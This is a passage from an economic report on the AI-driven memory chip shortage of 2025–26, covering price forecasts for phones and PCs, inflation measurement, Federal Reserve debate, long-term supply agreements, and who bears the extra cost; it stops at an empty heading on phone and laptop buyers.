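The premium share comes from Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026), which assumes a phone with 16 gigabytes of working memory and 512 gigabytes of storage. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Shipments to Drop in 2026 as Memory Shortage Pushes Prices Higher* gives an early Counterpoint estimate, from the start of the shortage, that parts costs rose about 25% for low-end phones and only 10% for premium ones. The gap has since narrowed because premium phones carry a lot of memory, which has become the most expensive component in many of them. DRAM alone now costs more than the main processor in a premium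 phone.

Cheap phones are still much more exposed, because parts make up more of their retail price. Suppose a $150 phone contains $100 of parts and a $1,100 phone contains $450. A 70% rise in the cost of parts would add $70 to the cost of the cheap phone, or 47% of its price. A 50% rise would add $225 to the cost of the expensive one, or only 20% of its price. In March Counterpoint expected retail prices to rise by about $30 for cheap phones and $150–200 for some flagships. A $30 increase would cover less than half of the cheap phone's extra $70, so its maker would have to lose money, remove parts or stop selling it.

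Buyers of expensive phones can also spread the price increase over time. Popal and colleagues note that long-term, interest-free payment plans are more common in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In August they forecast that iPhone shipments would fall 1.3% in 2026 and Android shipments 24.3%. Apple's scale and long-standing supplier relationships probably explain some of that difference, along with price.

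### How IDC's forecasts changed

IDC's forecasts for 2026 at first showed almost no effect from memory prices. On 2 December 2025, Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025) expected a slight decline in phone shipments and an average selling price (sales revenue divided by units) of $465, only about 2% more than in 2025. By February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had raised the price forecast to $523, and IDC raised it again in every later update.

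| Date of forecast | Phone shipments, 2026 | Average phone price, 2026 | Phone shipments, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | soft decline | $465 | |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +1.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14% | $586 | −12.6% |

The May shipment figures come from IDC (2026). The August figure for 2027 is estimated from IDC's later statement that it had cut that year's forecast by 72 million phones.

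IDC's forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments improved between August and December. It had expected a 27.2% fall in the second half of the year, but third-quarter shipments fell by a record 22%, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In February IDC expected a small recovery in 2027, but it now forecasts shipments of 953 million phones that year, the fewest since 2012, at an average price of $682.

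IDC expects the average phone price to reach $736 in the last quarter of 2026, up 42% from the same quarter of 2025. Last-quarter sales always include many new iPhones, so although $736 is above IDC's forecast for 2027 as a whole, the difference doesn't mean IDC expects phones to get cheaper in 2027. It forecasts that the average will peak in the second quarter of 2028, and that every major brand will raise its prices by 10–30%.

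PCs are on a similar course. In February IDC forecast that shipments would fall 11.3% in 2026 while revenue grew 1.6%, which implies that the average price would rise about 15%. Ubrani and Reith (2026) put that revenue at $274 billion. IDC now expects shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million. It expects the average price to rise 15.7% in 2027.

Other forecasters are less pessimistic about 2027. Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall 6%, about half the drop IDC expects, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). TrendForce thinks prices of NAND and of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, could start falling earlier in 2027 than it had expected. Both go into cheap phones, so budget models would benefit first. IDC's record over the past year is a reason for caution about all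 these forecasts. Its first forecast for 2026 was badly wrong, and it has revised its 2027 forecast at every update.

### Why the average price overstates the rise

The average selling price rises when companies stop selling cheap models, even if the prices of other phones stay the same. Suppose memory costs lead a company to raise the prices of its basic and premium phones by 10% and to make far fewer of the basic one. Its average selling price then rises by more than 10%, because premium phones make up a larger share of its sales.

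| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic phone | 60 sold at $120 | 20 sold at $132 |
| Premium phone | 40 sold at $700 | 40 sold at $770 |
| Average selling price | $352 | $557 |

The average price rises by 58%, although neither phone's price rises by more than 10%. The average is therefore a poor guide to what either kind of buyer faces. Someone who buys the premium phone every year pays 10% more, but a buyer who finds the basic phone sold out and takes the premium one instead faces an increase much larger than 58%.

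IDC forecasts a large change of this kind. Phones under $200 made up 533 million of the 1.27 billion shipped in 2025, or 42%. IDC expects them to make up 180 million of 953 million in 2027, or 19%. Over the same two years, it expects the average phone price to rise by 50%, from about $455 to $682.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If phones under $200 sell for $130 on average, the rest must have averaged about $690 in 2025 to give an overall average of $455. If both groups kept their 2025 prices and their market shares changed as IDC forecasts, the overall average would rise 29%, to about $585. Higher prices within the groups would account for a further 17%, since 1.29 × 1.17 is about 1.5.

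The true effect of the changing mix is probably smaller than 29%. On IDC's figures, shipments of phones at $200 or more would grow from about 734 million to 773 million while the whole market shrank by a quarter. Some of that growth must come from phones whose price rises from, say, $180 to $210, but the calculation treats them as $690 phones. Even so, if IDC's forecast is right, a shopper who replaces a mid-range or premium phone with a similar one in 2027 should expect to pay a good deal less than 50% more.

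## What official price statistics show

Government statisticians follow the price of the same product from month to month, so the loss of cheap models doesn't distort their indexes the way it distorts average selling prices. The indexes also make it possible to estimate how much AI demand adds to overall inflation. In the United States, more expensive electronics probably add less than half a percentage point directly, because electronics are a small part of household spending.

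The United States has two main measures of consumer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the consumer price index (CPI), which weights each product by what households say they spend on it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which takes many of its prices from the CPI but bases its weights more on what businesses report selling. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, aims for PCE inflation of 2%. Core versions of both indexes leave out food and energy. Neither index includes the memory that hyperscalers buy, because both cover only consumer spending.

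### Computers and phones in the CPI

Computer prices in the CPI had been falling for many years before the shortage. BLS's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) puts the index for computers, peripherals and smart home assistants at 33.7 in December 2025, compared with 100 in December 2007, an average fall of about 6% a year. Statisticians count a better computer at the same price as a price cut, so the index can fall by two-thirds without a typical laptop costing two-thirds less.

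The index started rising in January 2026. By March it was 4.6% above its December level but barely higher than in September 2025, before memory prices jumped. The increase since September was probably small because sellers still had older stock.

Larger increases came later in the year. The table uses monthly changes from BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026), published on 10 November.

| Category | Share of CPI | August | September | October | Three months |
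|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, peripherals and smart home assistants | 0.322% | +3.8% | +1.4% | +0.5% | +5.8% |
| Smartphones | part of a 0.400% category | −1.7% | +0.4% | +1.4% | +0.1% |
| Computer software and accessories | 0.030% | −2.2% | +0.4% | −1.5% | −3.3% |

Computer prices rose 5.8% over three months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports the increase that would result if prices kept rising at that rate for a year, but most of the three-month rise came in August. BLS checks most prices every month only in the three largest areas and every other month elsewhere, so some of Apple's late-June price rises may not have entered the index until August.

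Smartphone prices rose by only 1.4% in October, which was still a record, according to EconoTimes. IDC forecasts a much larger rise in the average phone price, but its figure isn't comparable because it reflects the loss of cheap models and covers countries where people buy far more budget phones than Americans do.

BLS has no figure for how much computer or phone prices rose in the year to October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped it from collecting prices that month. Its usual 12-month figures for such small categories are also imprecise. BLS's *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for computers, so a reported rise of 10% could easily be 7% or 13%.

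Computer prices have little effect on the overall CPI. Their 5.8% rise over three months added about 0.02 percentage points, and a 25% rise over a year would add about 0.08. Petrol prices rose 37.4% in the year to October, which added more than one percentage point by a rough calculation from BLS's weights. The CPI rose 3.7% in the year to September.

### Why software seemed to add so much to PCE inflation

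Early in 2026, "computer software and accessories" had a larger effect on core PCE inflation than any other category in this part of the economy, including computers and phones. In *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a note that the Federal Reserve published on 22 May, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) investigated the increase in this category's prices. Barbarino and Diercks are economists on the Fed's staff, and Stephen Miran had argued for lower interest rates as a Fed governor.

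The category's price rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026, or about 20% over those four months. Over the previous 25 years it had fallen by an average of 5.3% a year. Although the category makes up only 1.2% of core PCE, it added 0.66 percentage points to the annual core inflation rate of 4.4%. It also accounted for more than half of core goods inflation.

The short period makes the effect look large. Over the 12 months to March, the category added only about 0.1 percentage points to core PCE inflation, because the longer period includes months when software prices were still falling.

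The same price rise hardly affected the CPI, because software and accessories make up only 0.035% of core CPI. An annual rate of 73% would add about 0.02 points. The weights differ this much because BLS and BEA measure spending differently. BLS uses a survey in which the average household reported spending $27.52 a year on software, $3.48 on apps and $3.75 on portable memory, or less than $5 billion across roughly 130 million households. BEA starts from what companies say they sell to consumers, and counted $95 billion of spending in 2017.

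Neither figure is fully reliable. People may forget small purchases when they answer a survey. Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs, cited by Barbarino and colleagues, has pointed out that BEA's figure may include software people buy for work. If it does, the PCE index gives software too much weight.

The CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs. The PCE category contains only software and related online services, yet BEA used the CPI index to measure its price. So when NAND became expensive and flash drive prices rose, the measured price of software rose too.

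Barbarino and colleagues checked prices in online shops and found that those of the 20 best-selling flash drives had risen by about 70% since November 2025, after little or no increase the year before. Prices of blank DVDs and CDs had hardly changed, and those of Blu-ray discs were up 10%. They then calculated how much the software category would have added to inflation under several adjustments.

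| Adjustment | Category's annual rate of increase | Points added to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 0.66 |
| Remove flash drives and discs | 52.0% | 0.50 |
| Also count a quarter of recent gains in AI test scores as better software | 22.0% | 0.24 |
| Also count half of those gains | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Assume prices kept falling at their long-run rate | −5.3% | −0.07 |

The first adjustment contains a mistake. Barbarino and colleagues assume that flash drives and discs make up 30% of the CPI category, and subtract their contribution, 21.1 points, from the total of 73.1. But the PCE category has no flash drives or discs, so software should have its full weight. By leaving software at 70%, they in effect assume that the other 30% had no price change. On the note's own assumptions, software rose at an annual rate of 74.3%, slightly more than the CPI category as a whole, so removing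 the accessories correctly would barely change the result.

They also give flash drives the same weight as each of the three types of disc, so accessory prices as a group rise by only 19.5% in four months. Flash drives probably account for most of the spending, since few people still buy blank discs. The next table gives recalculated figures for how much software prices must have risen over the four months for the whole category to rise by 20%.

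| Accessories' share of the CPI category | If flash drives and discs count equally | If accessories are all flash drives |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (household survey) | 20% | 14% |
| 30% (statistical model) | 20% | −1% |

Flash drives could therefore explain anywhere from almost none to all of the category's rise. The 30% share comes from a model that fits the data poorly, so the survey's 11% is a safer guide. If the share is 11% and flash drives make up most of the accessories, software prices rose by about 14% and the mismatch explains roughly 30% of the category's increase. That is close to the note's own estimate of a quarter, although the note's method doesn't support that estimate.

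The adjustments for quality are much more speculative. If a program gets better and its price rises, part of the increase pays for the improvement, and a price index should leave that part out. BLS follows the price of the same program over time but doesn't explicitly adjust for quality. This worked reasonably well when companies sold a new version every few years and discounted the old one, but it works less well for subscriptions that companies update continuously, often with new AI features.

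Barbarino and colleagues estimated the improvement by comparing successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and other tasks. Scores rose by an average of 39.4% between November 2025 and March 2026. But a higher mathematics score is weak evidence of how much more a household values its video games or photo editor. The researchers treat the figure as an upper limit on the improvement in consumer software, and chose the shares of a quarter and a half for illustration.

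The last adjustment assumes that measurement error explains all of the category's departure from its long-run price decline. That is unlikely, since the price had already stopped falling in early 2024. Some software has also become more expensive to provide, partly because AI companies compete for the data centres that run it. AI demand could therefore also cause a real increase in software prices, unrelated to the memory in flash drives.

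### The change in method in September 2026

On 30 September 2026, BEA stopped relying on the CPI alone for software prices and revised its figures back to 2021. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the new index combines the CPI category with two producer price indexes, one for video games and one for hosting and similar online services.

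The new index should reduce the influence of flash drives, but probably doesn't remove it. By BEA's description, the CPI category that contains flash drives is still one of the index's three components. Horwich (2026), in the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, writes instead that BEA will eliminate storage media from its method. BEA did not adopt an adjustment for better AI, although KPMG's *No relief from inflation in July* (2026) describes the change as one.

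KPMG predicted that the revision would lower measured annual inflation by 0.1–0.2 percentage points. Most analysts expected core PCE inflation to fall by about 0.2 points, according to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026), but that estimate also covers new methods for legal services and investment management. BEA previously treated a rise in the stock market as a rise in the price of investment management, because managers often charge a percentage of the value of a client's investments.

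Core PCE inflation was 3.3% in July under the old method and 3.0% in August under the new one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. PCE Inflation Rises to 3.6%, Further Above Fed’s 2% Goal* (2026). Prices also changed between the two months, so the effect of the revision can't be isolated from these figures. Axios considers the new methods technically defensible but notes their awkward timing, after President Trump demanded lower interest rates and fired the head of BLS. Vikas Patel of Employ America, a think tank, asked BEA to be more open about the timing, the weights and the revisions to past figures.

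Core PCE inflation was back at 3.3% in October, and overall PCE inflation was 3.8%, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). The rise in the core rate from 3.1% in September may partly reflect the comparison with October 2025, when the shutdown left BEA without many of the CPI prices it needs and forced it to estimate them. Core prices rose 0.3% in both September and October 2026, so there was no obvious monthly acceleration.

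### AI's contribution to core inflation

Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) give a broader estimate in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. It covers video and information processing equipment, a PCE category that includes computers, televisions and software. Prices in the category rose 12.2% in the year to July 2026, whereas they fell 6.5% a year between 2015 and 2019. The category makes up 2.4% of core PCE, and its contribution to core inflation depends on which of two comparisons is used.

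| Comparison | Calculation | Contribution to core inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Prices had stayed the same | 2.4% × 12.2 | 0.29 points |
| Prices had kept falling by 6.5% a year | 2.4% × (12.2 + 6.5) | 0.45 points |

The first comparison gives the category's direct share of the 3.3% core inflation rate, about 0.3 percentage points. The second, which Mehrotra and Waugh used, estimates how much lower inflation would have been if electronics had kept getting cheaper as they did before the pandemic. They write that the "swing" from falling to rising prices added another 0.4 points.

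The same article estimates that tariffs added 0.2–0.4 points. Mehrotra and Waugh calculated how much each tariff should have raised the price of other goods, then checked whether prices of the goods with higher tariffs had risen more than they did in 2015–19. Both estimates use that period as the baseline, and on these figures AI added at least as much as tariffs. A Federal Reserve note from April, which Mehrotra and Waugh cite, estimates a larger tariff effect of 0.8 points as of February.

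The 0.4-point figure probably overstates the effect of memory prices. Software makes up about half of the category by weight, and the July figures predate BEA's revision, so they include the flash drive problem. Software prices had also stopped falling well before the shortage, so it is doubtful that the whole category would have kept falling by 6.5% a year. Mehrotra and Waugh attribute the entire swing to AI, but the prices of televisions and software subscriptions can rise for other reasons. Their estimate leaves out phones, which BEA counts elsewhere, but US phone prices have so far risen little.

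EconoTimes reports that analysts at TD Securities and Morgan Stanley named AI demand for chips and related goods as one factor in October's increases in electronics prices. KPMG attributed July's jump in consumer electronics prices to the cost of memory. These explanations cover only monthly price changes in a few products. An estimate of AI's total effect on inflation would also have to include other costs, such as electricity bills.

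### The debate at the Federal Reserve

Officials at the Federal Reserve disagree about what AI means for interest rates. Kevin Warsh, its chairman, expects AI to lower inflation over time by making the economy more productive. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that the Fed should not ignore the extra demand AI is creating now. Both could be right, since productivity may take years to rise, while companies building data centres are competing for chips today.

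Like Warsh, some officials at the Fed's June meeting expected AI to reduce production costs and inflation, but they thought this would take time, according to the minutes quoted by Horwich. Horwich also cites European research that found lower inflation in industries where more firms had adopted AI. This is only a correlation, and the firms that adopt AI first may differ from others in ways that also hold down their prices.

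US figures so far show little sign of lower inflation. Software is an obvious place to look because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, but software prices have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared. The index also includes flash drives, which makes this evidence less clear. Horwich compares three measures of economy-wide productivity, and none had risen unusually fast by early 2026. Earlier technologies such as electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, though companies are adopting AI faster.

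The evidence that AI has increased demand is stronger. Horwich reports that the five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend nearly $1 trillion by 2027, while all US private investment totals about $5.5 trillion a year. But investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy because housing investment has declined. Rising technology share prices have also made wealthy households richer. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimates that this wealth adds consumer spending worth 0.5–1% of GDP a year.

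The case for ignoring higher memory prices is that central banks usually ignore temporary price shocks. If electronics became 12% more expensive and then stayed at the new price, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to core inflation for a year and nothing after that. Even after that year, inflation would be about 0.16 points higher than if electronics prices had kept falling by 6.5% a year. Raising interest rates would also do little to make memory cheaper, because hyperscalers respond weakly to cost, and it could discourage companies from building new memory factories.

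McKay thinks the pressure from AI could last longer than a typical shock, because investment in data centres may continue for years. IDC's forecast that PC prices will rise further in 2027 is consistent with this. A long series of price shocks can be harder to ignore than a single one, because if people start to expect higher inflation, they may ask for higher wages and companies may raise other prices.

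The Fed raised interest rates by a quarter point in September 2026 and left them unchanged in late October (Cameron 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). Preston Caldwell, chief US economist at the research firm Morningstar, thinks continued AI demand could lead the Fed to raise rates several times in 2027, EconoTimes reports. The Fed next meets on 8–9 December. BLS publishes the November CPI a day later, and will again be able to compare computer and phone prices with those of a year earlier.

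## Who gets the chips when there are too few

A price index covers only completed purchases, so it doesn't show when a customer offers the going price and gets half its order, or nothing. Memory makers have had many such customers since late 2025, because they consider how much a customer buys, how long it will commit and how much it will pay in advance, as well as the price it offers.

### How memory makers choose their customers

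At first, profit margins mattered most in deciding who got chips. HBM was far more profitable than conventional DRAM. In October 2025, SK hynix told investors that chipmakers' preference for HBM was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025).

Margins now explain less about who gets the chips. Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, a transcript of its June call with investors, gives a gross margin of 87% for the unit that sells to phone and PC makers and 83% for the unit that sells to cloud companies. Yet Micron shipped fewer bits to phone and PC makers than in the previous quarter, and more to cloud companies. Phone and PC makers may have wanted less memory at such high prices, and a percentage margin is an imperfect guide because a chipmaker with a full factory cares about profit per wafer. But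 the figures suggest that cloud companies now get priority for reasons other than margin.

Chipmakers favour hyperscalers partly because serving one takes fewer salespeople and less testing than serving hundreds of small manufacturers that together buy the same amount. They also favour customers that commit to future purchases. A factory takes years to pay for itself, so a customer that promises to buy until 2030 is worth more to a chipmaker than one that pays the same price today but may stop buying in the next slump.

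### What a long-term agreement contains

The memory industry's new long-term agreements are much stricter than its old ones. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says the old "long-term" agreements lasted only 12 months and were in effect handshakes (박, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*).

| Term | Effect for the seller | Effect for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed volume, payable even if the buyer doesn't take it | Sales that can justify a new factory | A claim on chips in a shortage, but a bill for unwanted chips in a glut |
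| Price floor | Protection if prices collapse | A higher bill than the market price in a slump |
| Price ceiling | Lost income if prices keep rising | Protection against further rises |
| Deposit | Cash in hand, and security if the buyer defaults | Money tied up for years |
| No right to withdraw | A customer that can't leave when prices fall | The loss of its deposit if it walks away |

In an invented example, a company agrees to buy 10 million gigabytes of DRAM a year at the market price, but never for less than $1 or more than $1.60 a gigabyte.

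| Market price per gigabyte | Cost at the market price | Cost under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $25 million | $16 million |
| $1.30 | $13 million | $13 million |
| $0.50 | $5 million | $10 million |

If the market price is $0.50 and the company needs only 6 million gigabytes, it still owes $10 million. Each gigabyte it uses then costs $1.67, more than three times the market price.

Prices in Micron's largest agreements change each quarter between a floor and a ceiling, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. Micron says that even at the floor, its gross margin would be well above that of its best quarter in any earlier boom.

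Samsung's terms favour the seller in a different way. 虎嗅网's *详解存储长协* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs research that found Samsung's prices can fall by no more than 5% in a quarter but can rise without limit. Three quarterly cuts of 5% would lower a price by about 14%, whereas the contract price of a common DDR4 chip fell 64% in ten months in 2018–19.

Goldman also found that SK hynix had removed its price ceilings. But in October the company described prices that follow the market within a range agreed with each customer (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Its terms differ by customer and product, so some agreements may have a ceiling and others may not.

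Deposits favour rich buyers. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that customers had committed $32 billion to Micron under 26 agreements by early October, mostly as cash deposits. That is an average of $1.2 billion per agreement, though the largest customers probably account for nearly all of the total. Micron returns the cash in the later years of the agreement, so a deposit works much like a loan from the customer. Few small manufacturers could afford a large deposit.

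### How much memory makers have committed

Memory makers report their commitments differently. The table also includes Sandisk of the United States and Kioxia of Japan, which make only NAND. Samsung's figures come from 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*; SK hynix's from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*; and Kioxia's from 박 (2026), *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*.

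| Company | Agreements signed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 14 | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Samsung | 10, with 10 more under negotiation | Target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 |
| Micron | 26 | Over 35% of revenue through 2030 |
| Sandisk | 8 (August) | At least $93.9 billion of sales over about four years |
| Kioxia | | Target of 50% of NAND output in 2028 |

The figures for SK hynix and Micron cover signed agreements, while those for Samsung and Kioxia are goals. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that claim includes orders it is still negotiating, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

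*Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) reports higher figures, which supply-chain sources gave in September. They said long-term agreements covered about 70% of capacity at the two Korean makers and 60% at Micron. These estimates may include shorter contracts or deals that were close to being signed. According to Goldman, the usual share in 2023–25 was only 20–30%.

IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the industry's available DRAM and NAND capacity, Gangwar reports. Some of that half goes to carmakers and device makers that have agreements of their own. Cloud companies also buy memory outside their agreements, which leaves only part of the other half for consumers.

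Customers without an agreement bear most of any shortfall. Suppose makers produce 10% less than customers want in total, and have promised half of that output to customers with agreements. If those customers want only what they were promised, and get it, the others get 18% less than they want. If makers have promised 65% of their output, the others get 24% less. IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first, with relief for device makers only in the second half of 2028.

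### The order of buyers

Hyperscalers and Nvidia get memory chips first. Samsung's first five long-term agreements were all with leading data centre companies, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). People in the industry believe the companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. In late 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reportedly told suppliers they would take as much memory as they could get, whatever the price. Nvidia acknowledged large price increases but said it had secured enough memory.

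Even these buyers can't get everything they ask for. SK hynix said in October that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, though these requests may exaggerate their needs. Some customers may switch from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of 8, which would let them equip more processors with the same number of chips.

Apple and the other large device makers come next. IDC wrote in December 2025 that Apple and Samsung had the cash and the supply agreements to secure memory 12–24 months ahead. Large PC makers also have some protection. By February 2026 HP was building up stock, and Dell said it had enough inventory to meet its sales forecast, according to Invezz's *How are PC, smartphone makers handling memory chip shortage?*

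That protection is limited even for Samsung's phone business, which belongs to the world's largest memory maker. Samsung says mobile memory has been in short supply since the last quarter of 2025. Its phone and network equipment businesses together lost 600 billion won (about $450 million) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 스마트폰 최상위 모델에 무게…메모리값 상승 대응*. Samsung evidently hasn't supplied its phone business with enough cheap memory to keep it profitable.

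Carmakers have done better than the size of their orders would suggest. Nine of Micron's first 16 agreements were with smaller automotive customers, according to Fortune (2026), and General Motors has one of the 16, according to Mobility Global (2026). Micron has also started making DDR4, an older type of memory, in Virginia for cars, medical equipment, defence and other industries that still need it. Micron's automotive and embedded unit had the lowest gross margin of its four main units, at 79%, so the company was not simply choosing the most profitable customers. Carmakers keep buying the same chip for years, and Micron may also value the goodwill of a US government that wants secure supplies for industry.

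Telecom firms seem to be further behind. Broadband providers were among the companies whose trade associations complained to Washington in June. *삼성 “메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (김, 2026) reports that by late October makers of network equipment, along with phone and car companies, were seeking agreements with Samsung. They may be too late to get much. Samsung said in July that nearly every customer wanted an agreement and that it could not meet all the requests, according to *三星电话会* (董). Since then, customers that already have agreements have asked for more memory and longer terms.

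Small device makers rank lower still. In early 2026 some reportedly received DRAM quotes that changed by the hour, which made it almost impossible to price a product that takes weeks to build. Suppliers also demanded faster payment or cash in advance. The chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese designer of controller chips for SSDs, said in February that at least one chipmaker wanted three years' payment up front.

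People who buy parts in shops and build their own computers are last in line for chips. IDC predicted in December 2025 that they and small local PC assemblers would suffer most, and that large brands would win customers from them.

### Empty shelves and changing prices

On 3 December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory sticks and SSDs to the public for 29 years. It planned to keep supplying shops until February 2026. Micron said the closure would improve supply for its larger, strategic customers in faster-growing markets. Most of the chips that would have gone into Crucial products probably now go to data centres and large manufacturers. Shoppers can still buy memory sticks from module makers, which depend on the same few chip suppliers.

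Shops in Akihabara were already rationing memory with purchase limits meant to stop hoarding. Limits spread the stock among more customers and leave less for resellers than raising prices until the queue disappears. In the United States, some shops stopped displaying fixed prices in November 2025 and sold memory at the day's market price.

Some products were delayed, and others may be. Valve reconsidered both the price and the release schedule of its Steam Machine. Invezz cites reports that the shortage could also delay Sony's next PlayStation and a headset from Meta, although Meta is one of the hyperscalers that get priority for server memory. A company may delay a product because it can't get chips, or because it thinks too few people would buy the product at a price that covered its costs.

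Graphics cards use GDDR, a type of DRAM that competes with other types for wafers. In December 2025 unconfirmed trade reports said Nvidia would cut its output of gaming cards by 30–40% in the first half of 2026. The following month Nvidia said memory supply was limited but it was still shipping every model in its GeForce gaming range.

When memory is scarce, Nvidia has a reason to favour cards that bring in more money per gigabyte. The RTX 5060 Ti launched in 2025 at $379 with 8 gigabytes and $429 with 16. The same 16 gigabytes could go into two smaller cards selling for $758 or one larger card selling for $429, though the pair needs a second processor. One of Nvidia's professional cards holds 96 gigabytes, as much as six 16-gigabyte gaming cards, and costs thousands of dollars. Cheap gaming cards with plenty of memory are therefore likely to become scarce first.

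### Storage and processors

Data centres now dominate demand for SSDs as well. Micron earned nearly $10 billion from data centre SSDs in the summer quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as a year earlier and over two-thirds of its NAND revenue. Data centres may take a smaller share of the chips than of the revenue, because an SSD for a data centre can cost more per gigabyte than storage for a phone.

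Hard drives store data on magnetic discs rather than memory chips, but data centres want them too. By February 2026, business customers had reportedly booked Western Digital's hard drive output for the whole year. The two shortages reinforce each other, since a data centre that can't get hard drives may buy SSDs instead. Micron expects to sell more SSDs as they replace hard drives.

Processors for ordinary computers have also been scarce, because chipmakers have too little capacity and favour server models. These processors come from different factories, so new memory plants won't end that shortage.

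### Shortage or high price

A shortage means that a buyer willing to pay the going price can't get the product. If the product is available but costs more than the buyer will pay, the problem is its high price. The memory market has had both problems, partly because it has more than one going price. A small manufacturer that can't get chips at the contract price faces a shortage, but it may find the same chips on the spot market for about twice as much.

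| Product | Main problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Shortage | Requests at SK hynix exceed twice its supply |
| DRAM under contract | Shortage | Micron's customers in Japan get about half of what they ask for |
| DRAM on the spot market | High price | Sellers cut prices in November 2026 to clear stock |
| Memory kits in shops | Some shortage in late 2025, now high price | Purchase limits in Akihabara; kits are now on sale for several times their old price |
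| Standard NAND chips | Shortage, now easing | Buyers switched to other types; contract price fell in November 2026 |
| Hard drives | Shortage for large new orders in 2026 | Western Digital's output was already booked |
| Phones and laptops | High price | Most models remain on sale, but many of the cheapest have gone |

Contract prices don't rise enough to end the shortage because many change only once a quarter and some have a ceiling. Chipmakers may also prefer to charge a regular customer less than it would pay, since they will need its orders in the next slump.

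The disappearance of cheap phones feels like a shortage to someone with $100 to spend, but a buyer with $150 can usually still find a phone.

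## Who pays and who gains

When memory becomes more expensive, phone makers pay the increase first, but they may pass most of it on to shoppers by raising their prices. Economists call the question of who ends up bearing a cost its incidence. A cost falls most heavily on those who can least easily change what they buy or sell.

In a competitive market, the share of a small cost increase that buyers bear is the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand, with both treated as positive numbers. If the elasticity of supply for phones is 2 and buyers of expensive phones have an elasticity of demand of 0.5, those buyers bear 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, of the extra cost. With the same elasticity of supply, buyers of cheap phones whose elasticity of demand is 3 bear 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, and phone makers bear the rest. These shares cover only money, so they leave out the loss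 to someone who can't afford the new price, who pays nothing extra but may be worse off than anyone who does pay.

### Higher payments and missing devices

Some of what device buyers lose becomes income for memory makers, which economists call a transfer. The rest is the value of devices that nobody makes or buys.

Suppose a unit of memory costs $4 to make, and device makers buy 100 units at $10 each. The price then rises to $30, and they buy only 80. They pay $20 more for each of the 80, which transfers $1,600 to memory makers. They also go without 20 units, each of which was worth between $10 and $30 to them and their customers. If those units were worth $20 on average, they lose another $200, because each used to cost $10. The total effect depends on why the 20 units no longer reach device makers.

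| | AI companies buy the 20 units at $30 | Memory makers never make the 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Device makers and their customers | −$1,800 | −$1,800 |
| Memory makers | +$2,000 | +$1,480 |
| AI companies | $0 or more | $0 |
| Total | +$200 or more | −$320 |

If AI companies outbid device makers for memory chips, the total gains exceed the losses, although the winners don't compensate the losers. The losses are larger than the gains if suppliers instead hold back output to raise the price, but device buyers lose the same amount in either case. In these totals, a dollar gained by a chipmaker's shareholder also counts the same as a dollar lost by a family buying its first phone.

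At the prices of a year earlier, the DRAM sold in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $43 billion. Buyers paid $192.6 billion, about $150 billion more. If data centres took 50–70% of the chips, as the estimates cited by CSIS suggest, and paid the average price, they paid $75–105 billion of the increase. Other buyers, including makers of phones, PCs and cars, paid the remaining $45–75 billion. Data centre owners therefore probably pay most of the extra cost of memory.

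### Phone and laptop buyers

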